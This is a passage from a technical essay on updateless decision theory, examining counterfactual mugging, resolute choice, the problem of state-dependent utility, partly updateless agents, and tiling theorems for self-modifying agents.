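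An updateless agent keeps that agreement by giving up consequentialism. Even after the coin lands tails, it prefers a plan that loses $100 on tails but wins a prize on heads to one that just loses the $100, although both plans pay the same on tails. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. If dynamic consistency is attractive because it leads agents to carry out good plans, it gives little support to updating in cases like this one.

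Galanis also proves that, for a single agent, one half of dynamic consistency is equivalent to information never having negative value. In the mugging, information does have negative value for an updater, which would pay almost $4,950 to avoid learning how the coin landed before answering Omega.

Being updateless is different from distrusting evidence. Kovach studies conservative agents, whose probabilities after an observation are a mixture of the prior, with weight δ, and the properly updated probabilities, with weight 1 − δ. Such an agent pays Omega if δ is above about 0.02, because it still gives heads some probability. But if δ is above about 0.59, it also mistakenly carries an umbrella under a clear sky. An updateless agent pays Omega too, but it doesn't carry an umbrella when the sky is clear.

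### Resolute choice

Philosophers and economists defended giving up consequentialism before anyone proposed UDT, mostly on behalf of people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that a risk someone has borne can still matter to them after it fails to materialise.

*Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, by Bradley and Stefánsson, discusses a case from the economist Peter Diamond that shows the appeal of this. Someone has one good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie and tosses a coin because that is fairer than just picking one. The coin favours Robbie. If only the future matters, giving Robbie the good without another toss looks unfair again, so there is a reason to toss once more, and then again after that. Someone who remembers that Bobbie had a fair chance can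 give Robbie the good.

Edward McClennen's defence, resolute choice, is closer to updatelessness. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains it with a person who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict. Once they start, they will prefer to continue. A myopic chooser starts, planning to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned, treating "evaluation at the initial decision point as dispositive of evaluation in the future". If all three heard about Omega's game before the toss, the myopic chooser would plan to pay and then refuse, the sophisticated chooser would look for a cheap way to bind itself, and the resolute chooser would pay without needing to be bound.

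According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think that rationality requires sophistication. The main worry about resoluteness is that the later self has to act against its current preferences only because an earlier self planned it. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) questions a common argument against people with non-separable preferences, that they end up badly off by their own lights. If they value a prospect in its own right, and not just for its possible outcomes, their choices over time don't show that they are irrational.

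Neither defence carries over to UDT unchanged. Diamond's chooser cares about chances themselves, whereas a UDT agent may care only about money and take the heads branch into account because Omega's payoff there depends on what the agent would do on tails. A resolute chooser needs an earlier plan to stick to, but Nesov's agent never made one because it first heard of the game after the coin had landed.

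### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's own theory doesn't need an earlier plan. It tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, its current utilities and its options. The value of a strategy S is the sum over worlds w of

(initial probability of w given S) × (initial utility of w).

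The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does what that strategy assigns to its present problem. This is very close to UDT 1.1. What the agent has learned helps to determine which problem it is in, but not how it evaluates strategies. (Meacham allows both a causal and an evidential reading of "given S".)

Meacham also describes a version that uses the agent's current utilities and averages over what the agent now believes its initial probabilities might have been. An agent whose values have changed acts on the new ones, but still judges strategies from its position before the evidence came in. This makes it updateful about values and mostly updateless about facts, much as the respondent to chantiel proposed.

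The obvious objection is that an agent should act on what it believes now, not on what it believed at the start. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "should" already means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. He thinks the theory is justified to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively right. That is a fair reply to a charge of incoherence, but it makes the theory's justification depend heavily on intuition, and he admits that some of the verdicts are strange. For example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Under the theory she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the theory ranks strategies as if she would carry them out.

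The choice of initial probabilities is also a problem. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use whatever the agent happened to believe first. He prefers the probabilities the agent ought to have with no evidence, but this leaves open what those probabilities are.

### Acts, policies and whole procedures

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can agree that paying was the better policy. The philosopher William MacAskill takes a similar view in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an essay about a close relative of UDT. He evaluates acts and policies separately, and holds that the best policy can prescribe an act that isn't the best one available. On this view, the updater's loss shows only that its theory of action doesn't pick the best policy, which isn't a defect in a theory of action.

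MacAskill's Bomb case makes the gap as wide as possible. An agent must take one of two boxes. It can see a bomb in the left box, which will burn it to death if it takes that box. Taking the right box has a small cost. A predictor put the bomb there only if it expected the agent to take the right box, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Ex ante, it is better to have a policy of taking the left box even on seeing a bomb, unless burning to death is more than about 10²⁴ times as bad as the small cost. But many people think it would be absurd for an agent that can see the bomb to take the left box.

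Demski disagrees that the two sides are just asking different questions. He thinks a decision problem has to specify what happens when we put a given decision procedure into it, as well as the agent's beliefs and options at one moment. He illustrates this with the Smoking Lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. A causal agent smokes. If it knows that agents like itself always smoke, it can't also believe that smoking is a sign of the lesion in its own case, so the story can't be true of that agent. Its beliefs and options at the moment of choice look consistent, and we notice the fault only when we ask what the whole procedure would do. Demski then scores procedures by their average results, and by that measure paying Omega is better.

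How far this favours UDT depends on what the agent is allowed to get wrong. Demski requires the agent's probabilities to match what happens when the procedure runs. If this requirement applies only to how likely each observation is and what follows from it, UDT does best. A stricter version also covers cases where Omega only imagines the agent. Omega then can't make an imagined agent certain that the coin really landed tails, so the agent has to allow for being imaginary. An updateful agent may therefore pay, for the reason that Cooper and colleagues give.

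Demski also admits a real cost. UDT gives the best procedure for each problem, but no single procedure is best for all of them, because the agent has to bring its own prior and the prior may not fit. Causal and evidential theories don't need this extra ingredient. (The causal theory does need information about what causes what.)

Demski's other argument is about what makes something a single agent. An agent's decisions normally serve a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against one another. This is persuasive in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where both selves lose by updating. It is weaker in the original mugging, where the tails self pays and only the heads self gains, because the two sides dispute whether these selves share a purpose. Demski allows that an agent could refuse to pay if it treats the coin's outcome as relevant to what it cares about.

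MacAskill's distinction between acts and policies doesn't make an updater reflectively stable. Rewriting itself means replacing one policy with another, so an updater that can do this before the toss has to compare policies, even if it strictly distinguishes them from acts.

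## Whether facts and values can be separated

Even an agent with no wish to rewrite itself might be unable to update on some things and not others. In the exchange about Earth and Htrae, the respondent proposed updating on whatever clarifies the utility function, but later doubted that this made sense. We can trade an agent's probabilities off against its utilities, so it may have no definite utility function to update on while staying updateless about the rest. The respondent thought partial updatelessness might therefore be incoherent or indeterminate. These are different problems, as a small example shows.

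### Trading probability against utility

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, argues that a bet for money may not reveal a probability. Suppose an agent is indifferent between receiving $1 if there is no hyperinflation in the next ten years and receiving $10 if there is. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent either way, it must give hyperinflation a probability of 1/11, because 10/11 × 1 = 1/11 × 10. But if hyperinflation makes a dollar worth only a tenth as much, the same indifference implies a probability of 1/2.

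We get from the first description to the second by multiplying the probability of hyperinflation by 10 and dividing the value of a dollar under hyperinflation by 10. The two probabilities are now 10/11 each, so we divide both by their sum, 20/11, to make them add up to 1.

| Description | Probability of hyperinflation | Value of $1 without it | Value of $1 with it | Probability × value, without and with |
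|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1/11 | 1 | 1 | 10/11 and 1/11 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/2 and 1/20 |

Under both descriptions, a dollar without hyperinflation counts ten times as much as a dollar with it. Every ex ante value under B is 11/20 of the value under A, so the options always rank in the same order under both.

The same exchange works for any number of states. Let the states s be matters outside the agent's control, P(s) their prior probabilities and u(s, f) the utility of policy f in state s. Pick any positive factor k(s) for each state and define

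Q(s) = k(s)P(s)/Z and v(s, f) = u(s, f)/k(s),

where Z is the sum of k(s)P(s) over all states. Then Q(s)v(s, f) = P(s)u(s, f)/Z. Since Z is the same for every policy, an agent with prior Q and utilities v makes exactly the same ex ante choices as one with prior P and utilities u.

### A fixed partition survives the exchange

An agent that updates on a partition compares policies inside each cell C by

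(the sum of P(s)u(s, f) over the states s in C) / P(C).

The exchange divides the numerator by Z and replaces P(C) with Q(C). Within each cell, these changes multiply every policy's value by the same positive number, so the agent still picks the same policy. Its choices depend only on the products of probability and utility, as a fully updateless agent's do.

Suppose Omega uses inflation instead of a coin. If the ten years pass without hyperinflation, Omega asks for $1. If there is hyperinflation, Omega pays $1,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $1. The policy of paying is worth 1/11 × 1,000 − 10/11 × 1 = 90 under A and 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 1 = 49.5 under B, so an agent that doesn't update on inflation pays under either description. An agent that does update on it loses 1 by paying when there has been no hyperinflation, so it refuses under either description. Once we fix the partition,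 the choice of description makes no difference. Partial updating is therefore not incoherent in itself.

This argument assumes that the policy doesn't affect how likely each state is. If it does, Z can differ between policies and the exchange may change their ranking. For example, A and B rank every bet on inflation the same way but differ on whether preventing hyperinflation is worthwhile. Suppose the agent holds $100 and can reduce the risk of hyperinflation. If we take the utilities at face value, it has no reason to do so under A. Under B, its money is worth 100 without hyperinflation and 10 with it, so it would pay something to reduce the risk.

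### Which facts are about values

Suppose we tell the agent to update only on facts that bear on its values, instead of giving it a partition. Under A, a dollar has the same value in both states, so inflation is only a fact about the world, and the agent stays updateless about it and pays Omega. Under B, inflation changes what a dollar is worth, so the agent updates on it and refuses. The two descriptions agree on every ex ante choice, but the instruction leads to opposite actions under them. The charge of indeterminacy therefore holds against this instruction, though not against partial updating as such.

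It might help to define value-relevance more narrowly, so that a fact counts only if it changes the order in which the agent ranks outcomes. Dividing utilities by a positive number never changes that order, so the exchange can't affect this test. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an agent's choices leave its probabilities almost completely open but settle how it ranks outcomes, and the differences between them, within every state that matters to its choices. By this test, inflation isn't value-relevant under A or B, since more money is better in both states.

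But the test depends on how we describe the outcomes. Consider a farmer who wants to spray a field unless insects can suffer. If the outcomes are "sprayed" and "unsprayed", learning whether insects can suffer reverses the farmer's ranking. If the outcomes are amounts of food and suffering, the ranking stays the same and the farmer only learns what spraying does. The same is true of chantiel's AI. If the outcomes are "a utopia on Earth" and "a utopia on Htrae", the AI values different things on each planet. If they are "a utopia in the world I come from" and "no utopia there", it has the same values on both, which is how chantiel described it.

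A designer who wants partial updatelessness has to choose either a partition or a vocabulary for outcomes that implies one. The designer can do this, but the agent's ex ante choices don't determine which partition to use.

chantiel's version of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills the two boxes only for an agent that will take just one, shows what a bad choice can cost. If the cell is simply "X = Earth", it includes Earths with full boxes and Earths with empty ones. The agent sees that the policy of taking one box gets $1,000 and the policy of taking both gets nothing. If the agent instead treats the money in front of it as part of what "Earth" means, its cell contains only Earths with full boxes. Taking both then seems to be worth $1,010, and so the predictor leaves them empty.

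The respondent suggested that the AI could still take one box out of loyalty to the people it serves. Those people might see their counterparts in the predictor's simulation as so close to themselves that they would want the AI to act well there too. The respondent admitted that this might be vacuous, because it relies on people's intuitions about decision theory instead of giving the AI a theory. The approach would at least let the AI apply those intuitions in more situations than people could work through themselves.

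### State-dependent utility

Economists and philosophers call the exchange the problem of state-dependent utility, where utility can depend on the state of the world as well as on what the agent gets. The problem arises from Savage's theorem, which seems to let us work out an agent's probabilities from its choices. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains the difficulty with an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose two currencies trade one for one if a certain event happens, and otherwise a unit of the second buys two of the first. Someone who bets in the first currency as if the event had a probability of 1/2 will bet in the second as if it were 1/3. We get one probability by assuming that the first currency has a constant value and the other by assuming that the second does.

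Savage's axioms don't rule out either assumption. Baccelli points out that we could even represent all of Savage's agents as having the same uniform prior and put every difference between them into their utilities. He quotes the economist Edi Karni, who holds that the probability is unique only given "the convention that the utility function be state-independent", and that this convention has no consequences for choice.

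This supports the charge of indeterminacy but not incoherence. Both ways of splitting up the products represent the same orderly preferences, but we can't recover a single split from the agent's choices.

Further evidence can sometimes recover an agent's subjective probabilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the preferences that the agent would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* objects that this method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, but finds that an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. A later version of that system, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes each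 combine a state and an outcome.

In the inflation example, we could ask the agent to imagine that hyperinflation has a probability of one half, and ask in which of the two states it would rather receive an extra dollar. Under A, it has no preference, while under B, it would rather have the dollar in the state without hyperinflation. Nobody can actually offer it this choice, because nobody can set the probability of hyperinflation, which is why Karni (2003), in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities*, calls such preferences introspective. A person can probably answer the question by thinking about what money buys. An AI whose designers stored its probabilities separately from its utilities could look up the answer, but that wouldn't show that the designers had a good reason to split them that way.

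Some economists hold that choices alone can separate beliefs from utilities only if the agent can influence which state occurs, for example by preventing hyperinflation. Baccelli accepts that such influence may be enough but argues that it isn't necessary. Separation isn't straightforward even with influence, because Baccelli shows that if both probabilities and utilities may vary with the agent's act, the variations can cancel out and leave the agent's preferences looking like ordinary expected utility.

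Another approach is to find a prize that has the same value in every state. Matolcsi first replaces money with the experience of eating chocolate, and tests this prize on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a coin, wake Beauty once on heads and twice on tails, and make her forget each waking. If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, her bets imply a probability of 1/3 for heads. If two are worth no more than one, her bets imply about 0.38. So the probability still depends on a judgement about the value of repeated experiences. He then tries a different prize, a happy planet that appears far away and has no effect on Earth. This works for everyday questions like inflation, but it is unclear what the prize would mean when the question is whether we live in a simulation.

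The planet wouldn't work as a prize for chantiel's AI. The AI cares only about the creatures in the world it comes from, so a happy planet elsewhere is worth nothing to it, whether it comes from Earth or Htrae. It values a happier Earth only if it comes from Earth, and likewise for Htrae. To compare the value of a happier Earth with that of a happier Htrae, we would have to know how much each possible self's concerns should count, which is what the prize was meant to measure.

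### Probability as a measure of caring

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, suggests that a prior, meaning the weights an agent gives to possible worlds before it has observed anything, may itself be a kind of value. He considers other interpretations, in which the weights might be the agent's beliefs about which world is real, its beliefs about which of many real worlds it is in, or a measure of how real each world is. He finds all of these arbitrary, because the agent has no information yet that could justify one set of weights over another. Even a rule that favours worlds a short computer program could produce depends on the choice of programming language.

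Dai leans towards a view on which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. The weights are still arbitrary, but this may be less of a problem because people don't need a justification for what they care about. He concedes that the view may simply add another hard problem to those we already have about values.

One commenter objected that we could then choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Another replied that we don't care only about those worlds, and that choosing a more convenient prior wouldn't change this, just as changing our utility function wouldn't make everything infinitely good. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds were real probably wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets. This answers the objection that we could care about whichever worlds we like, but it doesn't explain why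 anyone should care about simple worlds in particular.

On this interpretation, updating is a change of concern. An agent that conditions on tails reduces the weight of every heads world to zero, so it stops caring what happens there. Baccelli proves that giving a state zero probability has the same effect on choices as giving everything that could happen in it the same utility. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices whether it has ruled out the heads branch or become indifferent to it.

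If every update narrows what the agent cares about, the distinction between updating on values and updating on facts largely disappears. A partition determines where this narrowing stops. This is coherent, but it leaves open why an agent should let its concerns narrow at all. People who think only one outcome of the coin toss is real can reject this interpretation and say that the agent has simply learned which outcome occurred.

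### Selfish values

Human selfishness looks like a change of concern of this kind. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent values its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward it expects to receive. The second has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. The third starts by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

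The agent with a built-in description of itself can have stable selfish values, but Dai doesn't think humans are like this, because nobody is born with such a description in their brain. He thinks the other two agents would refuse to pay Omega and so aren't reflectively consistent. Several commenters questioned whether this is clear for AIXI, since it is hard to say how AIXI would represent the problem.

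Dai gives a simpler case for anyone who doubts the verdict on counterfactual mugging. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist has an even chance of becoming either copy, so it values the first option at 0.5 and the second at 1. It wants the chooser to be generous, but a chooser who is still an egoist will take the 1 unit. Both copies exist, so the egoist can prefer generosity without caring about a merely possible self.

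One commenter suggested that selfish values need only a pointer to whoever has them, which would explain how people can be selfish without an inborn description of themselves. But the pointer refers to different things for different agents, just as "the world I come from" refers to different planets for different AIs. The agent still has to decide whether to serve only what the pointer picks out now or everything it might have picked out.

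Dai sees no obvious answer to this for humans. An AI whose concerns narrow as it learns would judge by its present values and freeze them. A person might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and return to their earlier values. If they went back to the values they had before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay about evidential decision theory, suggests that updating may be right for people with indexical values, which are defined with words like "me" and "here". The commenter then asks whether it is right to have such values, and notes that very few agents may have them if most rewrite themselves early on.

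### Caring less about other branches

Partly because of these problems, Dai has also considered agents between the two extremes, which might care less about branches they don't observe without becoming indifferent to them. He illustrates this with a counterfactual mugging with a $101 prize and a $100 payment. Under the prior, paying is worth 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = $0.50, so a fully updateless agent pays.

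Suppose that after seeing tails, an agent cares c times as much about money in the heads branch as about money in its own. If the prize is $101, the agent pays the $100 only if 101c is greater than 100, so c must be above about 0.99. With the original $10,000 prize, c only has to be above 0.01. An agent with c = 0.5 would therefore pay in the original game but refuse in Dai's version.

Since caring less about an outcome can be exchanged for giving it a lower probability, an agent that cares half as much about heads as about tails acts as if heads had a probability of 1/3 after it sees tails. In this game, it therefore behaves like Kovach's conservative agents. But this agent wouldn't carry an umbrella under a clear sky, as Kovach's agents might, because it knows that doing so doesn't help the versions of itself that see clouds.

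The agent would still disagree with its earlier self. Before the toss, it cares equally about both branches and wants to pay for the $101 prize. If it had always cared half as much about heads, it would be a UDT agent with an unusual prior. It is partly updateful because its weights change when it sees the coin.

Dai also proposes dividing the utility function into a part concerned with others, which stays updateless, and a selfish part, which changes as the agent makes observations. The exchange causes trouble here. Suppose that on tails, Omega asks for $100 of the agent's own money, and on heads, it gives $150 to strangers if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent values its own dollars and strangers' dollars equally. If it conditions its selfish part on tails, it weighs the full $100 loss against an expected gain to strangers of 0.5 × $150 = $75, and refuses.

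The same agent can also be described as giving tails a probability of 0.9. The exchange reduces the loss on tails from 100 to about 56 and raises the gain on heads from 150 to 750, which leaves every ex ante choice the same. But the expected gain to strangers is still 0.1 × 750 = 75, which is now more than the loss, so the agent pays. The answer changes because the agent adds a conditional average to an unconditional one, and conditioning scales up the selfish part by an amount that depends on the probability of tails. If the selfish part instead dropped the heads branch without scaling up what remained, the agent would compare a loss of 50 with a gain of 75 under both descriptions and pay both times.

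## What a partly updateless agent would turn itself into

Once its designers have chosen a partition, a partly updateless agent has a definite decision procedure, but it may want to change that procedure. The changes it would make depend mostly on what it already knows when it gets the chance to make them.

### Before and after the coin lands

Suppose an agent updates on one fair coin, X, but not on another, Y. Tomorrow, Omega will use one of the coins to play counterfactual mugging with the agent, at the usual stakes of $100 and $10,000. Today, before either coin lands, someone offers to rewrite the agent so that it pays whenever Omega asks.

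If Omega is going to use X, the agent will give up to $4,950 to be rewritten. Without the rewrite, the agent would condition on tails if it saw tails and refuse to pay, so Omega would pay it nothing on heads and the game would be worth $0. With the rewrite, the game is worth $4,950, because the agent hasn't seen X yet and so counts both branches.

If Omega is going to use Y, the agent will pay anyway, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself. *Open problem*, an essay on priors over logical facts, makes this point about agents that are updateless about all empirical facts. These agents already pay because they act on their prior, so a mugging with an ordinary coin gives them less reason, or none, to rewrite themselves.

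Now suppose the offer comes after the agent has seen X. On tails, accepting would cost it $100 and gain it nothing. On heads, it would like to be an agent that would have paid on tails, but on tails it would have turned the offer down, and that is what Omega's prize depends on. (This assumes a careful Omega. If Omega only ran the agent's current program and told it "tails", the self on heads could rewrite itself first and then collect $10,000.)

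| Coin Omega uses | When the offer comes | Most the agent would give for it | What it then does on tails |
|---|---|---:|---|
| X | Before it sees X | $4,950 | Pays |
| X | After it sees tails | $0 | Refuses |
| Y | Before it sees Y | $0 | Pays |
| Y | After it sees tails | $0 | Pays |

### Updateless from now on

Suppose the agent can install any policy it likes for everything it might observe later. Let K stand for all the facts it has updated on so far. It will choose

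the f that maximises E[u | K, π = f within K].

This is the rule the agent already used, with a fixed K in place of the cell. The new agent keeps every update its predecessor made and makes no more, so we can call it updateless from now on. It pays in games that use X if X was unresolved at the time of the rewrite. It also pays in games that use Y, whether or not it had seen Y by then, because its predecessor never updated on Y, so Y is not part of K.

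The date of the rewrite can therefore affect what an agent does long afterwards. Suppose two agents of the same design rewrite themselves, one on Monday and the other on Wednesday. X lands tails on Tuesday, both agents see it, and on Friday Omega asks each for $100. The Monday agent pays and the Wednesday agent refuses, although they now know the same things. Neither agent has any reason to change again, even though the difference looks arbitrary from outside.

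A late rewrite can also lose value when the agent has only partial evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands one way and may pay $100 if it lands the other way, but first it shows the agent some demonstration flips. Let p be the probability, given those flips, that Omega will ask. They consider two versions of Omega:

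- In version A, Omega pays if the agent would have handed over the $10 after seeing these same flips. Paying is then worth 100(1 − p) − 10p, so UDT 1.1 pays if p is below 10/11. It uses the evidence just as an updateful agent would.
- In version B, Omega considers all the flips the agent might have seen, and pays with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would have handed over the $10. UDT 1.1 now pays whatever the flips show.

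Suppose there are ten demonstration flips in version B, five each way, and only the count matters. There are eleven possible counts, all equally likely beforehand. An agent that became updateless before the flips hands over the $10, as UDT 1.1 does. An agent that becomes updateless after them can no longer change what it would have done after a different count. Its response to this count changes Omega's chance of paying by only 1/11. So handing over the $10 gains it 0.5 × $100 × 1/11, or about $4.55, at an expected cost of 0.5 × $10 = $5, and it refuses. (It might still pay if it took its own choice as evidence of what it would have done after other counts.)

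Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT acts as if it had updated whenever the two assumptions of the separable case are close enough to true.

### The successor of causal decision theory

Causal decision theory also isn't reflectively stable, as Demski and colleagues note, because in Newcomb's problem it recommends switching to a different theory. But the agent it would build isn't a UDT agent, because a causal agent judges a rewrite by what the rewrite would cause. If the predictor is going to examine the agent after the rewrite, becoming an agent that takes only the closed box causes the box to contain $1,000,000, so the agent gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If the predictor filled the box yesterday, leaving the visible $1,000 behind just costs the agent $1,000.

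The causal agent therefore builds a successor that takes one box when the prediction came after the rewrite and both boxes when it came before. If the successor can't tell which came first and gives probability r to the rewrite having come first, taking one box is better by $1,000,000r − $1,000, so it takes one box whenever r is above 0.1 per cent.

This successor also has a cut-off date, but it depends on what the agent could still cause. For the agent with the two coins, it depended on what the agent had yet to learn. The two dates can differ. Suppose Omega studies an agent on Monday and works out everything it will do, including whether it will accept a rewrite. The agent is offered the rewrite on Tuesday, and Omega tosses coin X on Wednesday. For a causal agent, Monday's prediction is already fixed, so agreeing to pay on tails brings an expected loss of $50 and no benefit. An agent that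 compares values of E[u | π = f] treats the prediction as depending on its policy, and values the same rewrite at $4,950.

### Which partial updaters would stay as they are

Let g be the policy the agent will in fact follow if it stays as it is. Before any costs, the most it can gain from a rewrite is

(the highest value of E[u | K, π = f within K] for any f) − E[u | K, π = g within K].

This is zero if every variable the agent would update on is already resolved. It is also zero if the remaining variables have no cross-branch effects, since g is then already the best policy. So an AI that has always known which planet it is on has no reason to change, and neither does the umbrella agent.

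An agent that updates on one coin it has already seen may have no reason to rewrite itself, but only because the chance to gain from a rewrite has passed. This kind of stability is a weak recommendation for the agent's design. It is also hard to keep, because an agent that updates on every coin will always have some that haven't landed yet, and it may gain from rewriting itself before they do.

An agent may also leave itself unchanged because it expects to gain little from a rewrite. If it thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Omega will ever play the game with X, the rewrite is worth about 50 cents, so the agent will decline it if it costs a dollar. If it thinks it equally likely to meet No-mega, which rewards those who would refuse, it won't want the rewrite at any price. So whether partial updating is stable depends on the problems the agent expects to face as well as on its partition.

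### A theorem for UDT 1.1

In August 2024, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* noted that there was no known tiling theorem for UDT. Demski and colleagues tried to prove one in March 2025, and they describe their results as mathematical sketches.

They begin with an agent that has a set of possible observations and, for each observation, a set of available actions. The agent's memories count as part of what it observes. Some actions are self-modifying, which means they force the agent to respond in particular ways to particular observations. Each self-modifying action has a harmless double that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

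We can then replace a self-modification in any policy π with its double and write the forced responses directly into the policy. Repeating this until no self-modifications are left gives the effective policy, eff(π). Suppose a robot's policy is to solder in the instruction "pay on tails" at breakfast, although its policy for tails is to refuse. Its effective policy is to pretend to solder at breakfast and pay on tails.

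Demski and colleagues assume that every policy has exactly one effective policy, which rules out endless loops of modification. They also assume that modifications always work, and they leave out modifications whose effects depend on the current policy. Their Policy Fairness condition requires that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The robot's expected utility can therefore depend on whether it pays, but not on whether it started with a policy of paying or modified itself into one.

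The theorem states that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let m be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(m), contains no self-modifications, so working out the effective policy a second time changes nothing, and eff(eff(m)) = eff(m).
2. The policies m and eff(m) therefore have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, E[u | π = m] = E[u | π = eff(m)].
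3. So for every self-modifying policy, there is a policy without self-modification that is just as good.

The agent may be indifferent between the two, but it never needs to rewrite itself to get a better result.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because UDT 1.1 picks its whole policy in one calculation, so no earlier self has to decide whether to trust a later one. They also think nobody could build a powerful agent that works this way, because real agents have to do some new thinking in new situations. They want a result that meets what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which requires a tiling theorem to allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do.

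### Theorems for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 looks more promising here because it chooses one response at a time while uncertain about the others. Demski and colleagues add an assumption called Policy Coordination to exclude cases where it fails to coordinate with itself. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, each response in that policy, judged alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual response.

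The red and green buttons violate this. Pressing green twice is best overall, but each green press can look worse when evaluated on its own. An agent that gives its other self only a 20 per cent chance of pressing green values green at $2 and red at $4.

With both assumptions, the proof is again short. Suppose that at some point UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action to everything else it could do. Its effective policy is just as good overall, by Policy Fairness. So by Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response at that point must look at least as good as the modification. But that response isn't self-modifying, which contradicts the supposition.

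Demski and colleagues object that the agent's trust in itself depends too heavily on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because they have assumed, boldly and without justification, that it thinks its own decisions are good, not because it has thought about how it makes them.

Their third theorem tries to repair this with five narrower assumptions. Limited Self-Modification allows each modification to force only one other response, which can't itself be a modification. The other four appear in the argument, which compares a modification with the best ordinary action:

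1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, making the modification is worth the same as performing its harmless double when the forced response was already part of the policy.
2. That can't be worth more than the best pair consisting of an ordinary action now and any response later.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least that well if its later self picks the later half of the best pair, even if it doesn't know what that half is.
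4. By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that this later half is also what UDT 1.0 would pick by considering the later response alone.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is certain that its later self will use UDT 1.0. So it can leave the later choice alone and simply take the best ordinary action now.

This time the agent reasons about how its later self will decide, without having to know the decision. Demski and colleagues still see several weaknesses. The limit on modifications is severe, although they expect some limit to remain even in better theorems, because an agent that changes itself permanently can't observe all the consequences in a finite time. The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations, which is hard to do without contradiction. Finally, Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess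 move will be before you know the move.

None of the three theorems covers a partly updateful agent. If the agent with the two coins expects a mugging with X, the third argument fails because the agent's later self won't use UDT 1.0. In the best pair, the later self pays on tails, but it will actually condition on tails and refuse. Forcing it to pay is worth $4,950, compared with $0 for leaving it alone.

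The first theorem does cover what this agent would turn into. An agent that is updateless from now on is UDT 1.1 whose prior is the probabilities the original agent has after conditioning on K, and the theorem places no restriction on the prior. The new agent therefore has no reason to rewrite itself again, as long as Policy Fairness holds.

### Follow-up work

Demski describes his next paper on the subject, *Communication & Trust* (2025), as an incremental improvement in his *Understanding Trust Project Update*. The earlier paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class, with known effects that never failed. In the new one, every action has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This seems more realistic, since an agent could damage itself by dropping something heavy as well as by editing its code. Demski's writing notes (abramdemski, 2025) trace the paper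 to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that communication between instances of UDT could improve the theorems.

A self-published manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption about the chess move. It allows the agent to expect up to ε less value from leaving the choice to its later self than the best pair would give. This error doesn't grow through the argument, so a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The manuscript then argues that, under certain conditions, a learning agent's average error shrinks towards zero over time. This would still allow occasional mistakes, so the agent might sometimes want a modification it would be better off without.

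One of the manuscript's conditions is that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no evidence about its choice in the other. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 if the other self cooperates and 0.2 if it doesn't, while action B is worth 0.8 and 0.1. A is better either way. But if the agent believes that its other self cooperates only when the agent chooses B, it will value A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it will prefer B. The manuscript also discusses ways to drop this condition, one of which requires the agent to explore.

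All of this work concerns UDT 1.0. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of a research mentoring programme, Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now works on trust for agents that update. He models human scientific progress and AI progress as two separate reasoners and asks when one should trust the other. A theorem about this might eventually help with partial updating, but trusting someone who knows more than you is a different problem from trusting a later self who will stop caring about your other branches.

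### Is only full updatelessness stable?

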